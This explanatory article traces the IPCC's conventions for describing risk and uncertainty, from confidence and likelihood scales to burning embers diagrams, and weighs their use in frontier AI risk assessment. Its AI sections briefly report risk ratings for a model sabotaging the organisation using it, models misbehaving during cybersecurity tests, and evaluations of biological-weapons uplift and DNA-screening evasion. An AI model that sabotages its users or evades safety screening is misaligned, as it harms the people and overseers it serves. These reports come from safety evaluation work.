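# IPCC risk framing and calibrated uncertainty language for frontier AI risk assessment

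## The IPCC and frontier AI risk assessment: the basic terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for governments. Since 1990 it has developed conventions for describing risks and for stating how sure it is of a finding. It splits a climate risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and uses coloured bars called "burning embers" to show how a risk grows with global warming. It states the likelihood of an outcome and its confidence in a finding on two separate scales. Since 2018 researchers have tried to apply these ideas to artificial intelligence, where companies and governments assess the risks of the most capable models without a common vocabulary.

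### The IPCC and its reports

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). Their representatives form the Panel itself, which meets in plenary sessions, makes the major decisions and elects a Bureau to guide the scientific work. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, and thousands more review the drafts.

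IPCC authors do no new research for the reports. The organisation runs no climate models and takes no measurements (IPCC, 2021). Its authors read and assess what others have published. They give priority to peer-reviewed papers, but the procedure in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* also allows them to use reports from governments and industry if they take responsibility for checking the quality. They may discuss what different policies would do, but they do not tell governments which one to choose.

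The IPCC divides its work among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, such as how far the sea will rise. Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, such as what a higher sea would do to coastal towns and how the towns could prepare. Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit the warming itself. An assessment report consists of one volume from each working group and a Synthesis Report that draws them together. A new one appears every five to seven years. The IPCC completed its sixth in March 2023 and began its seventh cycle that July. It also issues special reports on single subjects, including one on cities scheduled for March 2027.

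Each volume comes with a Summary for Policymakers, a short text of the findings that matter most for decisions. The authors draft it, and governments then approve it line by line, with the authors in the room to make sure that every change is consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments "accept" the chapters themselves as a comprehensive and balanced account without going through the wording, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet on approval. So when a Summary for Policymakers describes an outcome as "very likely", government delegates have had the chance to dispute that phrase and have approved it. The summaries also circulate more widely than any other IPCC product. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the approval stage, their sentences end up in ministers' speeches and press coverage.

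Agreement among so many governments is slow. A plenary in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without a timeline for the seventh report, after an impasse of nearly three years, Varadhan (2026) reported for Reuters in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027, so work can continue, but they postponed the timeline decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. They disagree about whether all three volumes should come out in time for a UN review of climate action due to conclude in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). These delays are a reason to hesitate before copying the institution, but they have little bearing on the conventions, which anyone can use without a plenary.

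### Who assesses frontier AI, and with what evidence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk assessment of such a model sets out what harm it could do, how severe and probable that harm is, and whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes assessment as part of a longer process, in which an organisation sets its criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria and then reduces them. The paper finds that most AI risk management standards predate frontier systems and suit narrower ones. It also finds no stable scientific consensus to build on, because the technology changes so quickly.

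Developers write many of the assessments themselves, in two main forms. A system card accompanies a model's release and covers its capabilities and safeguards. A risk report has a wider scope. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first risk report under the current version of its safety policy. The report covered all the company's models, including those only its staff use, and the measures meant to keep them safe. It rated each of four catastrophic risks in words. The rating was "very low but not negligible" for a model sabotaging the organisation using it, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for a model helping with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a dozen or more could appear in the time the IPCC takes to complete one assessment.

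Outside organisations also contribute. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Government institutes test models directly, and an earlier Anthropic system card has sections on work by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. International panels survey the whole field. Their best-known product, the International AI Safety Report, was modelled on the IPCC.

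Much of the evidence consists of capability tests, in which testers give a model tasks and score the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with restricted access, reports several in biology. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The scores are precise, but their implications for the world are less clear. In another test, a model designs DNA fragments that could get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in biology, and it intends to drop the test. Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026)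 reports that in August 2026 the company was "less confident in this assessment" of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

Human trials test more directly what a person could do with the model. In an uplift trial, one group works with ordinary resources and a second group also has the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In July 2025, this was the only such trial the institute listed across seven leading developers.

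Incidents are evidence of what has already happened. Anthropic (2026) published cases of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams and surveillance to weapons development. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often misuse occurs.

The remaining kind of evidence is expert judgement, and experts can disagree widely. For the same Anthropic system card, specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, the score for nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Averaging the ratings would hide this disagreement.

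IPCC authors weigh research from many separate groups and can judge how far those groups agree. Anthropic, by contrast, ran most of the tests in its system card in-house, on its own model. For a new model there may be no second study to compare, which matters for any attempt to apply the IPCC's approach to AI.

### Five words for describing a risk

The IPCC defines risk as "the potential for adverse consequences". It reached this definition in stages, and applying it does not require calculating a probability. Three of the basic terms describe what a risk consists of, and an icy pavement can illustrate all three.

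A hazard is an event, a trend or a capability that could cause harm. On an icy pavement, the ice is the hazard. Exposure refers to the people, systems or assets that the hazard could reach, such as everyone who walks along the pavement. If nobody uses it, the ice injures nobody. Vulnerability is how prone those people are to harm, including how poorly they can cope afterwards. A frail man of 85 who lives alone is more vulnerable to a fall than a teenager on the way to school. A town can reduce the hazard by salting the ice, exposure by closing the pavement, and vulnerability by handing out shoe grips.

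Hazard and risk are easily confused. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) told IPCC authors not to write "flood risk" if they meant only that floods would become more frequent or more intense, since the risk also depends on how floods affect people or ecosystems. Similarly, a model's virology score measures a capability, which is a hazard. The risk also depends on who could get access to the model and how well a health system would cope with an outbreak. Reisinger and colleagues also warned against calling everything a risk. Leaving the house can always end badly, they noted, but people wouldn't normally call it a risk that needs managing, though they might during a pandemic.

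The other two terms, likelihood and confidence, describe what someone knows about an outcome. Likelihood is how probable the outcome is. A commuter may estimate, for example, that her train runs late three mornings in ten. IPCC authors use fixed terms, such as "very likely", for published ranges of probability. Confidence is how well a finding is supported. If the commuter has kept a log for two years, she can have high confidence in her estimate. A visitor who has asked one person on the platform may give the same figure with almost no evidence for it. IPCC authors judge confidence from the evidence and from how far experts agree about it. The book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) explains that they assign a likelihood to a finding only where the evidence allows a numerical judgement. The IPCC did not settle the exact steps of the two scales until 2010.

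### Two coins at 50%

Likelihood and confidence are kept apart because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. Suppose thousands of tosses have shown one coin to be fair. A second coin comes from a workshop that makes biased coins, and nobody knows which way it is biased or how strongly, so every degree of bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally plausible. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but this figure is a fact about the first coin, while for the second it is an average over all the biases the coin might have.

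A person betting on a single toss can ignore the difference, but it matters if there is more than one toss or a chance to learn.

| | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads on both of the next two tosses | 25% | 33% |
| Chance of heads after 8 heads in 10 tosses | 50% | 75% |

The second row differs because heads on the first toss is evidence that the unknown coin leans towards heads. In the third row, ten tosses have moved the estimate for the unknown coin by 25 percentage points and left the estimate for the fair coin unchanged. Before placing a large bet, it would be worth paying for a few trial tosses of the unknown coin, but not of the fair one. A bettor told only "50%" cannot know which situation they are in.

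When a rating of AI risk changes, the rating alone doesn't show whether the model looks more dangerous or the tests look less trustworthy. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It kept the new rating in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that September. The stated reason was greater uncertainty, after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. This reasoning can be sound, because knowing less often does raise the estimated probability of a rare disaster. In an invented example, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 if the safety tests are reliable and 1 in 20 if they have missed something. An assessor who is 99% sure of the tests should put the overall chance at about 1.5 in 1,000. If her trust in them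 drops to 90%, the figure rises to about 6 in 1,000, even though her estimate for each case is unchanged. Readers need to know the reason for a change because a more dangerous model calls for stronger safeguards, while less trustworthy tests call for better tests. Anthropic explained its reason in the accompanying text, but a second scale, for confidence, would have included it in the rating.

That is a case for one of the three conventions. It is still unclear which of them would improve AI assessments, and with what drawbacks. Each has different ones. Calibrated wording is hard for lay readers to understand, and *Uncertainty* describes how it sidelines kinds of knowledge that do not fit the scales. Splitting a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability requires data on the people who could be harmed, which capability tests do not provide. In climate science, burning embers diagrams plot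 risk against global temperature, for which AI has no agreed equivalent.

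## 1990 to 2010: separate scales for confidence and likelihood

The first IPCC reports had no common scale for uncertainty. In 1990 Working Group I grouped the findings in its summary under headings that showed roughly how sure its authors were, and a few chapter teams rated their confidence in words. In 1995 most Working Group II teams rated theirs in words too. In *Applied Methods for Documenting, Reporting, and Assessing Uncertainty*, Grambsch quotes the definition of "high confidence" from those years, which began "wide agreement, based on multiple findings". That definition already included both evidence and agreement. For much of the next fifteen years the IPCC attached probabilities to its confidence levels, before removing them.

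### Confidence as a number

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for use in the third assessment report. They defined five levels of confidence and gave each a probability range, so that "medium confidence" in a finding meant a 33 to 67% chance that it was correct. They also sorted findings by the amount of evidence and the level of expert agreement, using a grid of four boxes that ranged from "speculative", for findings with little of either, to "well established". Granger Morgan and colleagues reproduced the grid in a 2009 review for CCSP, the US government's climate research programme.

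Working Group II followed this guidance closely in 2001. Working Group I, which had more statistical evidence, used its own likelihood scale, on which "very likely" meant a probability of 90 to 99%. The IPCC (2007) conceded in its fourth report that these two groups had each been consistent internally but not with each other, and that Working Group III had not applied the guidance systematically.

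In May 2004 the IPCC (2004) held a workshop in Ireland to sort this out, and invited people who used its reports as well as climate experts. A four-page note for the authors of the fourth report followed. In it the IPCC (2005) defined confidence as the chance that a model, an analysis or a statement is correct, and likelihood as the chance of a well-defined outcome. It kept a separate scale, in words only, for evidence and agreement. The confidence scale changed with each round of guidance:

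| Confidence | 2000 guidance | 2005 note | 2010 note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | at least 9 out of 10 | no number |
| High | 67 to 95% | about 8 out of 10 | no number |
| Medium | 33 to 67% | about 5 out of 10 | no number |
| Low | 5 to 33% | about 2 out of 10 | no number |
| Very low | 5% or less | less than 1 out of 10 | no number |

The working groups still used different scales in the 2007 report. Working Group I wrote that hot extremes would "very likely" become more frequent. Working Group II had "high confidence" that poorer countries would find it harder to adapt their coasts. Working Group III judged government support important for developing new technology, with "high agreement, much evidence". Each label made sense in its own volume, but a minister who read all three summaries could not tell which finding was the most secure.

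A worse problem was that confidence and likelihood were now both probabilities, and the 2005 note had no rule for combining them. In its summary, Working Group II called it "likely" that human-caused warming had discernibly influenced many physical and biological systems. It also stated nearly the same conclusion with "high confidence". On the published scales, "likely" meant more than 66% and "high confidence" meant about 80%. Working Group II may have meant to describe two kinds of uncertainty, but nothing in the summary showed this.

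### Low confidence in a near-certainty

James Risbey and Milind Kandlikar objected in 2007 to some of the pairings the two scales allowed. For example, an author could call an outcome "virtually certain" (a probability above 99%) and have low confidence in the science behind it. But a probability that high already implies that the author knows the subject very well.

An invented example shows the conflict. A model gives an outcome a 99% chance, but the assessors have low confidence in the model, which under the 2005 definition means about a 2 in 10 chance that it is right. If the model is wrong, they have no other information about the outcome and put its chance at 50%. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 60%, which is too low to call "virtually certain".

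Risbey and Kandlikar wanted authors to be only as precise as their understanding allowed. Authors who knew little about a quantity might state only the direction of change, and they would give a full probability distribution only for quantities they understood well. The IPCC had already included a graded scale like this in its 2005 note, adapted in part from an earlier paper Risbey and Kandlikar wrote with Suraje Dessai.

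Another option is to include doubts about the science in the likelihood, as in the sum above. The 2007 Working Group I assessment of human influence on the climate did this. It started from statistical results and lowered the likelihoods to allow for uncertainties that the statistics left out, but did not specify by how much. A combined likelihood is enough for a single decision, but it hides the difference between the fair coin and the unknown one.

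Morgan and colleagues worried more about the words. In one study they described, experts on a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee assigned probabilities to "likely" and "not likely" as descriptions of the chance that a chemical causes cancer. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among members by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". The CCSP review therefore recommended tying every such word to a published range, and put much less emphasis on which range. It also recommended giving probabilities only for quantities that someone could in principle measure.

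However, the paper held that a probability can be given even when evidence is thin. As long as the question was precise, a wide distribution, or several different ones, could represent even the "speculative" corner of Moss and Schneider's grid. The IPCC decided against this view in 2010.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The push for reform came from a mistake about Himalayan glaciers in the Working Group II report of 2007. The report described the likelihood that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" as "very high", but its next sentence projected that they would only shrink, from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, by the same year. The source was a report by the environmental group WWF, not a peer-reviewed paper. In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph, one in a 938-page report, relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the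 standards of evidence had not been properly applied.

In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review. Climate science was already under attack over emails leaked from the University of East Anglia. A committee of twelve led by the economist Harold Shapiro wrote the council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), which came out on 30 August.

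The committee reread the reviewers' comments on the glacier paragraph. One reviewer had pointed out a contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer had cited research on growing glaciers in the western Himalaya, and the authors answered that they could not get the papers. So this was mainly a failure of review, and better vocabulary alone would not have prevented it. The wording was also muddled, because it applied "very high", a term from the confidence scale, to a likelihood. If the authors had been required to write down their evidence, their reliance on a single report would have been hard to miss.

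The review also found problems with claims unrelated to glaciers. Working Group II had expressed "high confidence" that in some African countries yields from rain-fed farming "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". This claim rested on a small number of unpublished studies, and the words "up to" arguably made it certain to be true. The group also had "very high confidence" that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. Authors can justify a higher confidence rating by making a claim vaguer, and the InterAcademy Council thought statements like these were too vague to be given any probability.

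The InterAcademy Council committee doubted that authors needed two scales. Authors could have very high confidence that rolling two sixes with fair dice is extremely unlikely, but the committee thought they could just call it extremely unlikely. It credited Risbey and Kandlikar with the same point, and agreed with them that a probability makes little sense unless researchers trust the evidence behind it. However, dice are a poor test of whether a confidence scale is useful, because the odds for fair dice are already known. Stating confidence does add information when the probability is for a coin whose bias is unknown.

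The committee made six recommendations on uncertainty:

- All working groups should rate evidence and agreement in their summaries.
- Authors should give a traceable account of how they reached each rating.
- They should use probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and state the basis.
- They should not use the confidence scale to put probabilities on ill-defined outcomes.
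- They should print the numbers for likelihood alongside the words.
- Where practical, they should obtain experts' probabilities through formal elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting their judgements.

### The procedure since 2010

People from all three working groups had met in California that July, before the review came out, to rewrite the guidance. They finished in November. According to *Uncertainty*, the fifth and sixth assessment reports both used the new version.

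In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), an annex on the fourth and fifth reports, the working groups' co-chairs explained how they had dealt with the six recommendations. They kept the five confidence levels but removed the numbers so that nobody could read them as probabilities. They followed the review only in part, since it had wanted all groups to use the evidence and agreement ratings in their summaries. Those ratings became the first step towards every finding, but readers of a summary would often see only the confidence level that authors derived from them.

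Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, asked author teams to start with the evidence. A team considers its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates it limited, medium or robust. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way make the strongest case. The team then rates agreement low, medium or high. The two ratings place a finding in one of nine cells, and the cell determines what the team may report:

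| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or likelihood |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

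Teams then assign a confidence level. Confidence rises towards the top right of the grid, but no formula determines it, and two teams with findings in the same cell may choose different levels. They must explain the choice in the chapter, in the traceable account that the review had asked for. Teams should report findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only on subjects of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting them.

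The team assigns a likelihood last. Mastrandrea and colleagues allowed one where the team had a quantitative basis, such as statistics, model results or a survey of experts. The table lists the seven likelihood terms beside the ranges that the CCSP review gave for the 2001 report.

| Term | 2001 report | 2010 note |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | more than 99% | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 99% | 90 to 100% |
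| Likely | 66 to 90% | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not ("medium likelihood" in 2001) | 33 to 66% | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 10 to 33% | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 1 to 10% | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% | 0 to 1% |

Teams may also use three other terms: "extremely likely" (95 to 100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%, up to 100%) and "extremely unlikely" (0 to 5%). If they have enough information for a narrower range or a full probability distribution, they should give that instead of a likelihood term.

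"About as likely as not" is the term most easily misused, because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues ruled out using the term that way. An author could use it for the next toss of the fair coin, but for the coin from the workshop she would have to report how little evidence she has.

The note also contains a revised version of the ladder from 2005, for findings about a quantity such as sea level:

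| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because they barely understand the process or cannot measure it | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of change | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | The likelihood of the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
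| A probability | A likelihood, with confidence "high" or "very high" |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, with confidence "high" or "very high" |

The last two rows answer Risbey and Kandlikar. Authors who are unsure of the science should not state a probability. If they do state one, readers may assume high confidence without being told. But the note is least consistent here, because letting authors omit the level of confidence when it is high or very high suggests that they could state a likelihood with medium confidence as long as they said so.

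Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that team members write down their own estimates before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. They also advised authors to consider stating a probability both ways, since readers react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state a finding as a fact, without an uncertainty label.

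### One finding, step by step

Climate sensitivity is the amount by which the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2007 Working Group I judged it "likely" to be between 2 and 4.5°C and "very unlikely" to be below 1.5°C. It also wrote that values well above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded", a phrase that was not on any scale.

In 2013, the group used the new note and judged climate sensitivity "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence), "extremely unlikely" to be below 1°C (high confidence) and "very unlikely" to be above 6°C (medium confidence). The statement about 1°C is the easiest to trace through the steps.

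1. **Evidence.** The authors had the warming that instruments have recorded, climate models, and reconstructions of climates in the distant past. These are separate lines of evidence, as the note requires for a strong rating.
2. **Agreement.** The lines of evidence agreed that a value below 1°C was hard to reconcile with the observations. They did not agree on the most probable value, and the authors declined to give a best estimate.
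3. **Confidence.** Several lines of evidence with good agreement on this point put the finding near the top right of the grid. The authors chose "high".
4. **Likelihood.** The studies gave numerical ranges, so a probability was possible, and the authors judged the chance of a value below 1°C to be 5% or less. The term for that is "extremely unlikely".

The evidence was weaker at the upper end, so the authors lowered their confidence to medium. They still gave a likelihood, though under the strict reading of the ladder they shouldn't have. This was surely more useful than "cannot be excluded". Planners could now work with a chance of up to 10% that sensitivity exceeds 6°C, knowing that this figure was less well supported than the one for the lower end. But they couldn't tell whether the 10% already allowed for the authors' doubts or whether they should raise it themselves.

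### Why "likely" goes up to 100%

In the 2001 scale, each probability belonged to one term. The ranges have overlapped since 2005, so an outcome with a 97% chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. Mastrandrea and colleagues pointed out that, as a result, calling an outcome "likely" makes all the alternatives together "unlikely", but they gave no reason for the overlap.

The later ranges are useful because authors often have evidence that a probability is above some level, but not that it is below a higher one. Under the 2001 scale, an author who wrote "likely" also claimed that the chance was below 90%, possibly without grounds. With the later ranges, "likely" commits her only to the lower limit. Under the guidance note, teams should choose the wording that conveys the most information, so an author with grounds for 97% should use a stronger term than "likely".

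The overlap can confuse readers. The InterAcademy Council pointed out that an outcome with a 55% chance is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not", which sound like different findings. Readers may also take "likely" to mean "likely, but not very likely", as they would in conversation. The boundaries are also deliberately "fuzzy", so that nobody needs to argue over 65% or 67%. Reviewers have disagreed about whether boundaries should be clean. Morgan and colleagues' draft scale had much more overlap than their final one, because reviewers wanted clean boundaries. According to the CCSP review, reviewers of an earlier US climate assessment had complained about clean boundaries, so the assessment blurred them. Morgan and colleagues' final scale put "likely" at above 50% to about 80%, so even a careful reader has to check which scale a report uses.

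### Unlikely disasters

A very small chance of a very large loss can matter more than the most probable outcome. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encouraged authors to report on the tails of a distribution (the extreme values at either end), in numbers where possible and in words otherwise. The 2007 report had shown the need for this. *Uncertainty* recounts that that report left the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets out of its assessment and noted the omission. A levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise will be very different from one built for the top.

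The note lets authors rate a cause and its effect separately in such cases. They may have little idea whether an ice sheet will collapse soon but be very sure that the sea would rise by metres if it did. A single rating for the whole chain would probably be "low confidence", which would hide how sure they are about the effect.

The scales fit these outcomes badly. Assessors normally assign a likelihood only when they have high confidence, and scientists seldom have high confidence about a disaster that has never happened. If assessors follow the procedure strictly, they give probabilities for well-studied risks but report only "limited evidence, low agreement" for some of the worst. Morgan and colleagues would have assigned those risks a wide range of probabilities too. Their approach lets a planner compare risks, though a range from nearly 0 to 30% may be too wide to help much, and a reader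 may remember only one end of it.

The likelihood scale also does not distinguish between risks below 1%. The two estimates for the invented AI disaster, 1.5 and 6 in 1,000, are both "exceptionally unlikely", and so is one in a million. An assessor with grounds for figures like these would do better to follow the note's preference and print the numbers.

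## 2001 to 2025: the burning embers diagrams

A burning embers diagram condenses hundreds of findings about the effects of climate change into a few coloured bars, whereas likelihood and confidence describe one finding at a time. The vertical axis shows global warming in degrees Celsius. Each bar covers one category of risk, and each colour stands for a level of risk, from white at the bottom through yellow and red to purple. The colours blend where the risk passes from one level to the next. A reader can see the risks at 2°C of warming by comparing the colours of the bars at that height.

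The burning embers diagram has its origin in the UN climate convention of 1992, in which governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. What counts as dangerous depends partly on values, and the IPCC may not prescribe policy, so a chapter of its 2001 report showed how risks grow with warming and left readers to judge which levels were dangerous. According to *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), the chapter team concluded that no single measure could capture the damage, because money lost, people affected and ecosystems destroyed cannot be added together. The team sorted the risks into five groups, called the Reasons for Concern. The table shows what each group covers and the warming, in °C above the pre-industrial level, at which its bar changed colour in the sixth report. The ranges come from the Met Office's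 *Reasons for concern*.

| Reason for Concern | What it covers | Moderate to high risk | High to very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Coral reefs, tropical glaciers, small island states, indigenous communities | Already under way | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Extreme weather events | Heatwaves, floods, droughts, wildfires | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Distribution of impacts | How unevenly the harm falls on regions and groups | 1.5 to 2.0 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
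| Global aggregate impacts | Worldwide totals, such as money, lives or species lost | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Large-scale singular events | Abrupt or irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 4.0 |

The groups overlap. A drought that ruins poor farmers is an extreme event, an unequal impact and part of the global total, so adding the bars together would count it three times. The IPCC has not ranked the groups by importance.

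### What each colour means

The colours have had written criteria since the fifth report. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) "burning embers"*, set them out in full. In short form they are:

| Colour | Risk level | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists cannot detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
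| Yellow | Moderate | Scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread, and rate as high on at least one criterion for "key risks" |
| Purple | Very high | The risk of severe impacts is very high, the impacts are largely irreversible or the hazard persists, and people or ecosystems have little ability to adapt |

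A key risk is one with potentially severe consequences. To identify these risks, authors consider how large and how likely the consequences are, when they would come and how long they would last, and how well people or ecosystems could respond.

The step from white to yellow depends on what scientists can detect, while the later steps depend on how bad the harm is. A harm that nobody has monitored can therefore stay white for longer than it should. The diagram also shows only the risk that human-caused warming adds, so white doesn't mean safe. Hurricanes, for example, killed people long before 1990.

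### The 2001 original

*The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) traces the diagram and its colours to a traffic-light scale that Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart proposed in 1991. Their scale turned from green to amber at 1°C of warming above the pre-industrial level and to red at 2°C, and they urged governments to stay well below the red. The team that drew the 2001 diagram also tried green, but dropped it because readers might take it to mean that some warming was safe. They started each bar with white instead, and used only yellow and red above it.

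The burning embers diagrams use temperature for the axis because it can be linked both to much of the research on impacts and to the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, which governments can influence. An AI version would need an axis that can be linked both to research on AI's impacts and to something governments can influence.

Research on impacts was sparse, so the authors often had to place the colours by judgement in meetings. Several of them described the arguments to Mahony for *Epistemic geographies of climate change* (2013). An early draft had a blue stretch in the economic bar to represent studies that found net gains from slight warming, but the team removed it because other studies found losses from the start. One economist recalled that the exhausted authors ended up with "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on", because they thought nobody would take the diagram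 seriously. Other interviewees thought the team had placed the colours very cautiously. These are memories from a decade later, and the team kept no systematic record of its judgements, so it is impossible to tell who was right.

### Why the 2007 report had no diagram

The fourth report updated the five Reasons for Concern in words but left out the diagram, partly because of timing. Some of the 2007 chapter's authors were reluctant to adopt the 2001 framework wholesale, since they had a larger and faster-moving literature to assess. A few American authors decided over dinner to propose a new version of the diagram, but it was too late for the chapter, so they offered it for the Summary for Policymakers. This gave government delegates a procedural objection, because the summary would have contained a diagram that was not in the underlying chapter.

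Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, said that four countries dependent on fossil fuels "accepted the text but refused the figure" as "too much of a judgment". Grist, drawing on a New York Times report by Andrew Revkin, named the main opponents as the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Some Working Group II leaders also disliked the diagram, according to Mahony and Hulme.

It is odd to accept the text and refuse the figure, since both rested on the same judgements. But the text had room for qualifications, while anyone looking at the figure could see at a glance that a bar turned red at a much lower temperature than it had six years earlier.

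Smith, Schneider and colleagues then submitted the work to *Nature* and *Science*, where reviewers called it subjective and asked for a clearer explanation of how the evidence led to the colours. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2009 as *Assessing dangerous climate change*.

### Purple, and a confidence rating for each transition

The diagram returned in the fifth report in 2014, with purple as a new top level and a more systematic method behind it. Teams across Working Group II identified 102 key risks in their own fields. The chapter on the Reasons for Concern sorted these into eight groups and used them to check where each bar should change colour, but still set the final positions by consensus.

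They also began to rate their confidence in the transitions on the IPCC's five-level scale. By the sixth report these ratings were standard, and they show differences in certainty that the colours do not. For large-scale singular events, the sixth report assigns high confidence to the transition to moderate risk (0.7 to 1.0°C), medium confidence to the transition to high risk and low confidence to the transition to very high risk. The world has already warmed past the first transition's temperature range, whereas the last transition depends on uncertain projections of sea-level rise.

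The Topograph (2014) reported that much of that year's negotiation among governments seemed to be about whether to mark policy-target temperatures, such as 1.5°C, on the diagram.

### How far the transitions moved

In most cases the assessed risk at a given temperature has risen from one report to the next. The table below shows where the bars turned from yellow to red. Smith and colleagues measured warming from 1990, so the figures for 2001 and 2009 include an extra 0.6°C, roughly the warming before that date.

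| Reason for Concern | 2001 report | 2009 update | Sixth report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1.6 to 2.6 | Starts just above 0.6 | Already under way |
| Extreme weather events | 1.6 to 2.6 | Starts just below 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Distribution of impacts | 2.6 to 3.6 | Starts between 1.6 and 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Global aggregate impacts | Starts between 2.6 and 3.6 | Just above 2.6 at most | 1.5 to 2.5 |
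| Large-scale singular events | Above about 4.6 to 5.6 | Starts around 3.1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The transition for large-scale singular events moved furthest. The fifth report put it at 1.6 to 3.6°C, and a special report in 2018 lowered the upper end to 2.5°C. New research explains much of this change. Researchers had found that ice sheets shrank during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already becoming unstable.

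In the bar for extreme weather, the red moved to a lower temperature partly because the hazard looked worse and partly because people looked more vulnerable, and the bar does not separate the two. Smith and colleagues cited stronger projections of heatwaves, floods and droughts, as well as the European heatwave of 2003 and Hurricane Katrina, which had shown that rich countries coped less well than expected.

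In 2014 the assessed risk from extreme weather at a given temperature went down slightly. One probable cause is a new rule that a bar could turn yellow only if scientists could detect impacts and attribute them to climate change. Zommers and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the diagrams, think that new research explains most of the movement between reports, but they did not attempt a full analysis of the causes. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the 2007 chapter had worked on the 2001 one, and a different group can look at the same evidence and place a risk level at a different temperature. Nobody recorded enough for the early reports to rule out this explanation.

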